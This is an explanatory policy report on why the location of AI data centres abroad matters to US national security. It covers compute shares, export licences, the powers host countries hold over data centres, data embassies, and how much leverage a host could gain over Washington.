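# Why the location of AI data centres matters to national security

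## What AI data centres are, where they stand and why their location became a security question

An AI data centre is a building or campus that holds thousands of specialised chips and the power, cooling and networks they need. Companies use these sites to make AI models and run them for customers. Most of the world's computing power for AI is in the United States, but American companies also build in Europe, Asia and the Gulf. Since about 2024, people in and around the US government have argued over whether some of these foreign sites endanger American security. They fear that a foreign government might use a data centre on its soil to put pressure on Washington, that the contents might reach China, or that a war might destroy the site. Host governments, in turn, fear that they will come to rely on chips and services that Washington can withhold.

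### What is inside, and what it is worth

The chips do the arithmetic, supplying the processing power that specialists call compute. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, models a US data centre that draws 100 megawatts and puts its value over a twelve-year life at roughly $10 billion. Computing equipment, mainly chips, accounts for most of the capital cost, and its price varies little from country to country. A 100-megawatt site is large, but no longer large enough to train the leading models. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips running by December 2025, with more than 200 megawatts of capacity.

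*The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a scoping paper from Brookings, another Washington think tank, lists proprietary software, training data and model weights as the valuable contents of a data centre besides its chips. Weights are the numbers that a model has learned, and they fit in a large file. A thief who copies the file can run the model on any suitable chips without the developer's safeguards. For a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time), that file may be the product of years of research and enormous spending on compute. Chips are harder to carry off, but the paper notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, while the much larger WSE-3 from the chip maker Cerebras is hard to steal.

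The power connection is a less obvious asset. Owners replace their chips every few years, but a grid connection for hundreds of megawatts can take years to obtain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay would cost their model data centre about $550 million, more than if its electricity price doubled. Sites that already have power are therefore scarce, and an owner cannot move the connection elsewhere if relations with the host country deteriorate.

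### Training and inference

Developers use these buildings for training, which means making a model, and for inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests. During training, thousands of chips work on the same problem for weeks or months and exchange results constantly, so they have to sit close to one another. The site can be almost anywhere that has enough power, because no customer is waiting for an answer. For inference, a site near the users gives them faster answers and lowers the cost of moving data.

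How much a nearby data centre helps depends on the task. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a request from Dubai to Virginia and back takes at least a tenth of a second. A person who waits a minute for a long report will not notice that delay. It is noticeable in a spoken conversation, and it adds up when a program makes hundreds of requests one after another.

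A company that trains its models in the United States but serves customers from data centres abroad must still keep the models' weights overseas, because chips need the weights to run a model. If it serves customers from sites in ten countries, it keeps copies in all ten. These inference sites are therefore targets, though less valuable ones than training campuses, which also hold unreleased models and research code. Brookings regards sites for frontier development, including those that run inference for research, as the most exposed.

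The balance between training and inference affects how strong an incentive companies have to build abroad, and forecasters disagree about how that balance is changing. The International Energy Agency wrote in 2026 that AI's energy use had shifted decisively towards inference, and the consultancy McKinsey expects inference to overtake training in energy demand from 2027. An August 2025 study by the Electric Power Research Institute and the research organisation Epoch AI found the trend unclear, since developers may respond to higher demand by training even larger models.

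### Where the compute is

In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, according to Epoch AI, which tracks known clusters of AI chips. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who work with the same data, treat the Chinese figure as a lower bound because it covers only verified systems and China discloses little about its infrastructure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share in 2025 at less than 5%. They add that all the publicly reported major AI data centres in Europe together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon and Anthropic site in New Carlisle, Indiana.

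Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026, using customs records and production data, that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The earlier count lists working sites, while this one follows shipments, so the drop from 15% to 10% does not show that China lost ground. Epoch's yearly estimates, as relayed by Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, show the American share of new compute rising from 60% to 63% a year between 2022 and 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

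The US share of AI compute is therefore not falling, but the world total is growing so fast that the amount abroad is rising anyway. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's AI research institute, HAI, puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip) and its growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year. At that pace, other countries would hold more buildings, chips and copies of model weights each year even if their share of the total shrank.

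Location is also a poor guide to who owns or uses a data centre. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. This figure is close to the 72% located in the United States only by coincidence, because these companies own sites abroad and other companies own large sites in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that many clusters serve customers over a network, which the industry calls remote access, so the people who use a cluster may be in another country. A map of data centres therefore shows which government could send inspectors or soldiers into them, but other records are needed to learn who profits from the chips or trains models on them.

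### How location became a security question

The US government came to the question through its controls on chip exports. An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item, such as an advanced AI chip, to a given buyer or country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants these licences. The government can require one even for a chip made in Taiwan and shipped straight to a third country, because US export law also covers foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, software or machinery, as leading AI chips do.

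The United States introduced controls on AI chips aimed at its adversaries in 2022 and tightened them in each of the next three years, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Sales to the Gulf soon needed permission too, so officials were in effect already deciding, case by case, where data centres could be built. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the policy researcher Lennart Heim described the practice before 2025: Microsoft would need one licence to build a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and the Emirati company G42 would need another to import a Cerebras chip.

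In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made an early and much blunter case against building abroad in *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024). He argued that the clusters then being planned might run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. If they stood in a Gulf autocracy, spies could use physical access to steal the weights more easily, and perhaps pass them to China. The host could also seize the buildings and run AGI itself. Even the implied threat of seizure could give it leverage over the United States like that of oil exporters in the 1970s. Aschenbrenner compared chip factories abroad to foreign uranium deposits, and AGI data centres abroad to nuclear weapons built and stored in another country.

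The passage is only a few paragraphs long and relies mainly on analogy. It gives no example of a host that did any of these things and no estimate of how likely they are. The nuclear comparison suits seizure better than theft, since a stolen warhead is missing from the arsenal, while the owner of a copied file still has it and may never notice the theft. The risk also depends on how capable the models become. Aschenbrenner thought AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", but conceded that China would gain little from the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of the time, without the know-how behind them. He also complains at length in the same essay that AI companies in San Francisco protect their secrets badly. If he is right, what matters is how much risk a foreign site adds to already poor security at home, which the essay does not try to measure.

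*Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that talk of AI as a contest for national survival helps to bring about the dangerous world it describes. This is a serious objection to the idea of a race, but it does not refute the narrower point that whoever controls a building can more easily get at the machines inside.

In January 2025 the Biden administration announced caps on exports of AI compute to most of the world. The Trump administration dropped them and in May 2025 announced agreements for very large AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which turned a hypothetical worry into a matter of current policy. *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, welcomed the deals because they would give American AI companies more compute and relieve the power shortage, and judged the security concerns real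 but manageable. CNAS's report took a position in between, recommending that frontier training stay in the United States and among its closest allies while other partners received less powerful clusters, partly to keep them from turning to China. It also said that the caps had shown other governments that Washington was able and willing to ration compute, and that even close allies were facing domestic calls for non-American suppliers.

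Gulf states were offering AI companies capital and sites at the same time. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, had argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. But in a 2025 message to staff, obtained by the magazine WIRED, he said that Anthropic would seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar, although this would enrich dictators. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, his reason was that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and staying at the frontier without it would be substantially harder. The quoted remarks are about investment and do not mention where to build, but a company that needs a government's money has less bargaining power with that government over anything else, including the location of data centres.

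On 1 March 2026, Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. The Brookings paper, published that August, opens with the attack. Its central question is which assets and kinds of work can go to which countries, and under what conditions, rather than whether frontier data centres should ever be built abroad. This is a better question than Aschenbrenner's, because a site that answers customers' requests in an allied country has little in common with a campus that trains unreleased models in an unstable region. However, the paper is a plan for nine months of research, and it lists risks without yet estimating their probability or severity. Part of the project's funding comes from Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute.

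### The argument in outline

Put together, these statements make one argument with four premises:

1. The facility is valuable, because of its chips, the weights and data on them, its power connection, or the services that depend on it.
2. The host country can affect it, through law, police, control of electricity and borders, or its choice of friends and enemies.
3. The host's interests diverge from those of the United States, or may do so during the decades that such an investment is meant to last.
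4. The United States and the owner cannot cheaply prevent the loss or replace what they lose.

The harm can take several forms, including leverage and leakage. Leverage means that the host extracts concessions from those who depend on the site. The host may never need to carry out a threat, but the threat has force only if moving the work elsewhere would be slow or expensive. Leakage means that chips, computing power or model weights reach a rival, above all China, whether the host arranges it, tolerates it or fails to notice. Copied weights cannot be recovered, so protecting them depends almost entirely on preventing leaks.

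The premises account less well for physical loss, meaning the destruction or seizure of the site. A host country may seize a data centre because its interests have changed, but an enemy may also bomb one in a country whose interests closely match Washington's. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had struck the Amazon site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. If that was the reason, Bahrain's closeness to the United States helped make the site a target.

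## What host countries want, and what they can do to a data centre on their soil

### What the hosts are after

The main attraction for Malaysia is investment. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion), or 35.2%, of the investment its government approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The benefit to local people is less certain, since a finished data centre employs few of them relative to its cost and the chips come from abroad. Ng Sze Han, who oversees investment in the state of Selangor, complained of "limited spillover to the local economy" in a Reuters report published by Khaleej Times, *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). Selangor now wants 30% local content in areas such as chip design and cooling systems.

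India is giving up tax to attract the same companies. Its February 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services sold to customers abroad from data centres in India. The companies have to serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller. India is therefore counting on construction, electricity sales and the profits of local firms more than on tax from the foreign companies. The tax holiday may matter less than its length suggests. In the financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, losing the usual state tax breaks costs an American data centre $338 million over its life, about 60% as much as a year's delay. India came fifth of the ten countries in the model, but would come second if it could build a year faster.

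The Gulf states hope to export AI services. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM, a business news service, that the region was making itself part of America's computing network to serve places far from data centres in the United States. The Middle East has about 1 gigawatt of data centre capacity, with 2.2 gigawatts under construction and another 12 gigawatts planned. Gulf governments also want a say in the industry. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It is unclear how much influence this gives them. According to Anthropic's filing of October 2026, no Gulf investor held 5% of the company, the level at which it would have had to disclose the stake.

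Other motives come from fear of dependence. Governments use the term "digital sovereignty" to mean that a state should control the digital systems its people rely on. *The Geography and Geopolitics of Hyperscale* (Heyes, 2026) traces the European Union's push for a "sovereign cloud" to worry about relying on American hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest clouds. In its April 2025 plan, the European Commission called domestic data centres essential to European sovereignty, but building them has been slow. The Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its AI "gigafactories" that June, and a year later nobody had started construction.

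France has used foreign money to move faster. In February 2025 it agreed with the United Arab Emirates to build a gigawatt-scale AI campus. The partners, which include MGX, Nvidia, the French AI developer Mistral and the French state investment bank Bpifrance, later chose a site near Paris. The deal gives France capital and a large domestic site for Mistral to use, and it gives the Emirates a stake in computing power inside the EU. But the Emirates are the foreign investor here, so their property will be subject to French law and depend on the French grid.

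War gives governments another reason to want their own systems. Russia fired missiles at Ukrainian government data centres early in its invasion, and Ukraine moved data and services abroad. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026), Ukraine relied largely on emergency help from big technology companies because it had made few arrangements of its own. A government whose army uses AI to analyse intelligence or plan operations has to ask whether a foreign supplier would keep the service running in a war that the supplier's own government opposed.

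The United States has given host countries reason for this fear. Saudi Arabia buys advanced chips under a licence that the United States can revoke for a particular product or user. G42 and its cloud company Core42 can buy such chips without a licence, but their exemption ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gave data centres in Malaysia 90 days to obtain an American licence if they supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

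These aims conflict. An American cloud company can bring capital, chips and customers, but hosting one makes a country more dependent on the United States. If the country insists on its own operator, it may get a smaller data centre or have to wait longer for one.

### Who controls which layer

Control of a data centre has at least six layers, which often belong to different parties. The host state has authority over the land and, through its regulators and often a state utility, the power supply. A property company may own the building and rent out space in it, an arrangement called colocation. The chips belong to whoever bought them, but US export rules still apply to them after they leave the United States. An operator runs the machines, divides them among users and holds the administrators' passwords. The model belongs to its developer, which may be the operator or a tenant. The customer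 sends in data and requests.

The companies involved in a single data centre can come from several countries, as a site in the Malaysian state of Johor shows. YTL Power, a Malaysian company, says that it provides space, power, cooling and connectivity there. Speedmatrix ran chips from the American company Nvidia in a YTL data centre on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). Speedmatrix is the Malaysian subsidiary of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, and had also pledged its equipment as collateral to a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. YTL calls reports that its sites helped to transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue".

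The available figures are for the operator layer. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) used public information to record who operated 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. They weighted the projects by investment value, as a rough measure of computing power. American companies operated 18% of the projects but accounted for 48% of the value, and for 56% of the value of projects with a reported AI use. Domestic operators accounted for 11% of the value and Chinese companies for 5%. Every AI project whose chips the researchers could identify used American designs.

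No operator was found for 36% of the value. Excluding those projects raises the American share to about three-quarters. However, Chinese projects are hard to find in public sources, so the estimate may overstate the American share. The data also stop in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf deals and much of Europe's recent sovereignty policy. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but the gap between American and domestic operators is wide enough to support the main point that many governments have brought data centres onto their territory without bringing the operators under national control.

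Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the United States could claim some legal authority over. They start with an industry estimate that 54% of capacity is in the United States, then add 48% of the other 46% to get about 76%. This figure mixes a measure of capacity with a measure of investment. It also counts legal claims, and a government with a claim over a company abroad may still fail to get what it wants from that company.

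### What territory allows

A host's legal powers rest mainly on territorial jurisdiction, its authority over what happens on its soil. A state also has authority over its own companies abroad. Under the CLOUD Act, for example, American authorities can demand data from an American cloud company even if the servers are in Frankfurt, and China has comparable laws. A company can therefore receive conflicting orders from two governments. But international law does not allow one state's police to operate in another without that state's consent, so normally only the host can send officers into the data centre.

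The host can order a company to disclose data or change how it runs the site. Brookings warns that even close allies' lawful-access powers may not fit American interests. What a disclosure order yields depends on who receives it. If a colocation tenant has encrypted its data, the landlord can hand over only machines and unreadable files. A cloud operator usually knows who its customers are and may hold the keys to their data.

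Inspection and reporting rules let the host monitor a site more routinely. On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that data centres would be legally required to disclose their electricity use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs), the main type of AI chip, they import. He also wants to know where each site is and which operators and hyperscalers are behind it. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), he said some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and then re-exported them.

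Malaysia's requirement that data centres declare their GPUs is still a plan. The government expects to put a data centre bill before parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), and the requirement will cover only chips under US export controls. Malaysia would be using its power over its own territory partly to collect information that Washington wants. The trade ministry does not yet have details of operators' customers in China. One analyst pointed out that operators had never had to report this and that most have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Officials cannot work out the number of chips from electricity figures, because two sites that draw the same power can hold quite different numbers. The minister has not said whether companies must report models and serial numbers, or whether officials will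 visit to check.

Malaysia's reaction to the Speedmatrix allegations shows that a host is also limited to enforcing the laws it has. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required permits for exporting or re-exporting high-performance American AI chips. But *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported Johari as saying that he could not see what law would justify an investigation if Speedmatrix had bought the GPUs for use in its own data centres. The ministry said a day after his remarks that it was checking with customs whether the company had re-exported any chips. On 24 November, after the United States had blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia said it would advise every data centre operator to stop hosting or serving them, although its own law had not changed in the previous twelve days.

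Host countries can also bring data within their legal reach by requiring companies to store it locally. China, Russia and Türkiye do this for certain kinds of data, so a cloud company that wants customers there has to build or rent a data centre in the country. Heyes warns that this works best for large markets. A hyperscaler may build a costly data centre to keep its business in China, but it can stay out of a small country with a similar rule, leaving that country with less computing power. Türkiye partly avoids this problem because a data centre there can also serve neighbouring countries.

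Host countries also have less dramatic powers, such as taxes, permits and prices, that affect a data centre every year. Johor has banned two categories of very water-intensive data centres and requires new projects to show where their electricity will come from. Malaysia also intends to charge operators for power that they reserve but do not use, so a site that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50 would pay for the other 50 as well. That should discourage companies from holding scarce grid capacity for later. Richardson and colleagues found that 12% of the projects in their data had met a serious setback, most often because of politics or regulation in the host country or a shortage of money, energy, skilled staff or chips.

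A host country's most extreme options are to seize a data centre or disconnect it. A state can expropriate property on its territory. Investment treaties usually entitle a foreign owner to compensation, but the owner may have to spend years in arbitration to get it and is unlikely to recover the building. Cutting the power is quicker. An owner with its own generators can keep running for a time, but the generators and their fuel are also on the host's territory, so the host can cut off that supply too.

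### What the host does not get

A government that seized a data centre would gain the building, the power connection and the chips, but not the company that operated them. The chips and servers would be due for replacement within three to six years. According to EnterpriseAM, no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals. A state that had seized American property would be unlikely to get those approvals.

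Software is a more immediate problem. The Tony Blair Institute advises governments that use data centres abroad to check support arrangements, software updates and remote control systems, because each gives someone outside the building some control over it. A host that took a site by force would face the same problem. Its engineers might keep the machines running, but faults would build up without the operator's staff and the supplier's security fixes.

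Seizing the chips would not by itself give the host country the models. The developer may have encrypted the stored weights, and it may be able to delete them remotely if it has warning. Copied weights would remain useful, but the developer will keep improving its own version. The host could also use the chips to run models with public weights, which it could have obtained without seizing anything. Several years of computing power on good chips would still be a real gain for that purpose.

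### One cluster under three arrangements

Suppose a 100-megawatt cluster of American chips in a host country could have one of three owners: an American company that also runs it, a host-state firm that rents it to American AI companies, or the host state, which uses it for its own services.

| Power | US company owns and runs it | Host-state firm owns it, US companies rent it | Host state owns and uses it |
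|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the electricity or close the site | Yes | Yes, but a domestic firm loses its rent | Yes, but the state loses its own services |
| Obtain the data on it | Through an order to the operator, which may face a conflicting US order | Through an order to the local owner, which may hold only encrypted data, or to the tenants | Directly |
| Decide who uses the chips | Through regulation | Through the owner, if it is willing to break leases | Directly |
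| Take the chips | By expropriating a foreign company | By instructing or taking over a domestic firm | It already has them |
| Reach American model weights | By defeating the operator's security | By defeating the tenants' security, perhaps with help from the owner's staff | Only if an American developer has put them there |
| Powers left to Washington | Orders to the operator; controls on chips and software | Orders to the tenants; controls on chips and software | Controls on chips and software |

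The top row hardly changes, because any host can switch the site off, whoever owns it. Ownership does affect who bears the loss. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt site with current Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Under American ownership, a foreign company would bear most of that loss, while a host that ran the cluster itself would be shutting down software used by its own hospitals or ministries.

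Ownership matters more for what the host can do quietly. An American operator that receives a demand for data can tell its lawyers and its government, unless local law forbids it. A domestic owner with close ties to the state may simply comply. But American companies are least likely to put their best models on the machines the host controls most.

Renting is the awkward arrangement for Washington, because an American company may run valuable American models on machines that somebody else owns. The contract has to settle who may enter the server rooms, who holds the passwords and who installs updates. If the tenant controls all three, the site resembles an American one, but having an American tenant gives little protection if the owner controls them. Two data centres listed under the same ownership can therefore differ greatly in risk.

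### Data embassies

A host that wants foreign customers can promise not to use some of its powers. One way is to allow a data embassy, a facility in one country that holds another state's data under that state's law. Estonia, which had suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, made the first such arrangement, with Luxembourg, in 2017 to keep copies of its core government databases out of attackers' reach.

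The *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (Chambre des Députés, 2017) bars Luxembourg's officials from entering the premises without Estonia's approval, although both sides presume approval in a fire or similar emergency. Luxembourg may not search or seize the equipment or the data. If the two countries cannot settle a dispute by negotiation, three arbitrators decide it. Either country can withdraw from the treaty with 24 months' notice, but Luxembourg may then hand the equipment and data only to Estonia's representative.

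The site is not legally an embassy, though. Luxembourg's government told its parliament that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the 1961 treaty that protects embassies, does not apply to it. Estonia was also unsure whether the Convention would cover servers and, as Laura Kask explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, did not want to be the first to test this in court. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model*, 2026), the legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa takes the arrangement as evidence that a state can exercise digital sovereignty outside its territory. That is convincing for Estonia and Luxembourg, but both are members of the EU and NATO and have little reason to quarrel, so their bilateral treaty has hardly been tested.

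Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, would offer something similar to many more countries and to private companies. It provides for three kinds of "hub", each a data centre or a marked-off part of one. A private hub would hold only a foreign government's data and services, and a bilateral agreement would set its immunities. In an extended hub, an approved operator would work under the foreign country's law, and that country's government would have to guarantee the operator's compliance. In a virtual hub, a service provider would place a customer's content under the law of the customer's home country, and only that country's courts would have jurisdiction over it.

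An American AI developer that rented chips in a virtual hub could probably put its model weights under American law, because the draft's definition of customer content includes software and data. The building and its power supply would remain under Saudi law. An extended hub would protect more, but the US government would have to sign an agreement and answer for the company's conduct.

Both governments could gain from this. Analysts quoted by Computer Weekly in 2025 thought the law would help Saudi Arabia obtain restricted American chips. EnterpriseAM relayed Bloomberg's observation that data embassies could give the United States control over computing power inside the kingdom and help keep that computing power from China. Saudi Arabia would give up some authority over part of its territory in return for hardware. *Data embassies*, a sceptical essay in Internet Policy Review, describes the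 kingdom as selling sovereignty through a product that would run on American chips, cloud platforms and software. A third country that stored its records there would depend on both the Saudi and American governments.

The draft would also let Saudi authorities act against content in a virtual hub if they reasonably considered that hosting it might harm the kingdom or any other state, according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. The Council of Ministers could end any hub arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations ceased. The protections of a virtual hub would then last another 120 days, or longer if the termination notice allowed it. For the other two kinds of hub, the bilateral agreement would set the period, as Al Tamimi's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) explains. CMS's *AI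 laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* lists the law as not enacted.

So the immunity would be weakest in the disputes where a foreign owner would most want it. The Vienna Convention is firmer, since it obliges a host to respect an embassy's premises even after relations break down or war begins. Yet that rule failed in November 1979, when Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The prime minister opposed the seizure and resigned within days, but Ayatollah Khomeini, the leader of the revolution, endorsed it. Although the International Court of Justice ordered Iran to give the embassy back and free the hostages, Iran held the last of them until January 1981. Legal immunity can prevent routine searches, court orders and lawsuits, and it increases the diplomatic damage a host suffers if it interferes, but it cannot stop a government that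 has decided to accept that damage.

The harm from a broken promise depends on what is in the building. The servers in Luxembourg hold copies of Estonia's data, and Estonia controls the encryption. If Luxembourg broke the treaty, Estonia would lose a backup and could make another one elsewhere. The 120 days in the Saudi draft would also be plenty of time to copy files, but not to replace a large AI cluster. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the time from approval to running chips at about 22 months even in the Emirates, the fastest of the countries they studied. An owner without spare capacity and power elsewhere could save its models and still lose most of two years of computing.

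## Whether dependence on foreign data centres gives the host leverage

A company that could lose two years of computing has good reason to stay on friendly terms with its host. Dependence on foreign data centres could give the US government a similar incentive. Brookings warns that if large parts of the American AI industry relied on foreign sites, host states could gain "structural leverage" over American decisions and use it in a diplomatic dispute. The Middle East Institute says geopolitical leverage is one of the main things Gulf leaders want from AI.

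Dependence on foreign data centres gives a host country leverage only if that country holds a meaningful share of the compute and moving the work elsewhere would be slow and expensive. The host must also be able to threaten credibly to cut off access, and the threat must be serious enough to change what Washington does.

### The share in one country

No single foreign host is close to dominating the market. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries combined.

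*Datacenter Delusions*, by Leicht, uses oil as a guide to how much of the world's compute a host would need for leverage. A major oil power of the 2010s controlled about 5% of world production. Leicht estimated that the Emirati chip deal of May 2025 could eventually give the United Arab Emirates 5–10% of the world's compute at best, against perhaps 2% for the EU's gigafactories and France's large projects combined. The deal centres on a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, while the whole Middle East now has about 1 gigawatt of data centres of every kind. The world's total compute is also growing quickly. Leicht thought the Emirates might have 2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Those 2 million would be 12% of the 17.1 million in Stanford's count, but less than 4% of the total after one more year of growth at the rate Stanford gives.

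Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that even a single-digit share of world compute could "inflict real costs" if the host could credibly take it offline. They do not estimate the harm, and a country's share is a poor guide to it. A host with 3% could do more harm than one with 8% if it had the only campus that could train a particular model and the other mostly ran customer services that could move elsewhere. An April 2026 Epoch AI newsletter said that even a long war in Iran would matter little to the global compute build-out unless it escalated dramatically. That suggests the industry did not yet depend much on the Gulf, although most of the capacity planned there had not been built.

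The Biden administration's abandoned export rule would have required American data centre companies to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States, and they could have put no more than a quarter in countries other than the United States and 18 close partners (Collins and Bronk, *AI Geoeconomics*, 2025).

### The cost of moving out

Marks argues in *The Landlord Question* that Saudi Arabia plans to act like a landlord, supplying the building and the power while tenants bring chips, models and customers. These tenants, Marks argues, cannot switch suppliers as easily as oil buyers can, because their data, weights and customer relationships are tied to the site. Yet the essay also calls inference "migratory", which suggests that some of the tenants' work could move elsewhere.

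A host's leverage depends partly on whether the developer has spare capacity elsewhere. A developer that does can copy its software and weights there and leave within days. If every other site is full, it has to wait for a new one to be built, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect to take 42 months in Germany, almost twice as long as in the Emirates. Spare capacity is scarce at present, and they quote Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, as saying that the company's biggest problem was a lack of power rather than a glut of compute.

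Training is harder to move than inference, but for now less of it depends on foreign hosts. According to Marks, American frontier developers have committed most of their training compute through 2027 in long-term deals with Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Broadcom. That leaves only marginal training runs for the Gulf to attract.

Brookings compares the danger of relying on foreign data centres to that of America's reliance on chip factories in Taiwan, though it calls the analogy imperfect. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*. As with those factories, companies build data centres where it is efficient and may later find that replacing them takes years. But a developer that loses a data centre can buy the same equipment again and install it wherever there is power, whereas a country that loses access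 to TSMC cannot buy its manufacturing skill elsewhere.

Brookings thinks AI infrastructure is unlikely to become as concentrated as chipmaking, but it is concerned that training clusters that are slow to rebuild might gather in a few places abroad. That is conceivable. An unnamed American official said in 2025 that, under the Emirati deal, the world's most powerful training site in 2029 could be in the Emirates. Even then, developers would still have other sites.

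Taiwan's chip factories worry Washington mainly because China might attack or blockade the island, and much less because Taiwan's government might withhold chips. The analogy therefore better supports the fear that the United States will have to defend its data centres abroad than the fear that a host will use them to extract concessions.

### Whether a host would carry out the threat

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a country or bloc with a meaningful share of AI compute to the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. In one way compute gives more leverage than oil, because customers would notice a cut-off at once. Countries keep oil reserves for emergencies, but nobody can store answers to questions that users have not yet asked.

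A cut-off is expensive for whoever owns the chips. Unused computing time can't be sold later, as oil left in the ground can, and the chips go out of date even when idle. Oil producers also control their resource at its source. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf* points out that compute can't be controlled at any single point, because it depends on chips, software, energy and data centres. A host may control the energy and the building, but it imports the chips and software.

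Those imports give Washington leverage of its own. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that only the United States can supply high-end chips at scale, so it can ask for concessions, such as limits on Gulf investment in Chinese AI companies, in return for continued access. China could not easily replace that supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

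American companies may also control the updates, the models and the administrators' accounts. For this reason, War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) treats data centres in the Gulf as a source of American power over the host countries. It recommends "snapback" clauses, which would automatically reduce a partner's computing allowance if, for example, a banned supplier gained access. But it calls this leverage fragile, because it disappears if the sites fail or the safeguards are not put into practice.

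A host that seized American chips would lose access to future chips and scare off other investors. Leicht calls this "strategic suicide" in ordinary commercial times. He suggests that a large compute exporter could take the milder step of restricting supply while claiming energy shortages, double bookings or necessary repairs. The owner might suspect a political motive but be unable to prove it, which would make retaliation harder. But the host could hardly demand anything in return for ending a shortage it claims not to have caused.

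Leicht makes an exception for an escalating conflict between the United States and China. If the host expected the next few months to settle the contest, the loss of chips in later years would deter it less. It could change sides and take a large stock of computing power with it. That threat is believable only in a severe crisis, which is also when Washington would least want to lose the machines.

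### How the balance changes as chips arrive and age

The two sides' bargaining power also depends on when a dispute breaks out. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* discusses how leverage will shift over the years the deals take to carry out. The United States can limit or withdraw export licences. The Gulf states can freeze their payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or try to seize the chips.

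Before the chips are delivered, the United States has more leverage than the host, because refusing an export licence leaves the host with an empty building. Leverage shifts towards the host once the chips are running, because the investors have spent their money and cannot easily move the site, and refusing a licence affects only later shipments. Political economists call this shift an obsolescing bargain. The classic cases are mines and oil fields, where governments offered generous terms to attract foreign companies, then demanded a better deal for themselves after the companies had built.

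Unlike mines, though, AI chips go out of date in a few years. Suppose a host held 10% of the world's compute and received no more chips. If world capacity kept growing 3.3 times a year, the host's share would fall to 3% after one year and below 1% after two. Even if capacity only doubled each year, its share would fall to 2.5% after two years. The host's leverage would therefore be greatest soon after a large delivery of chips and would then decline quickly.

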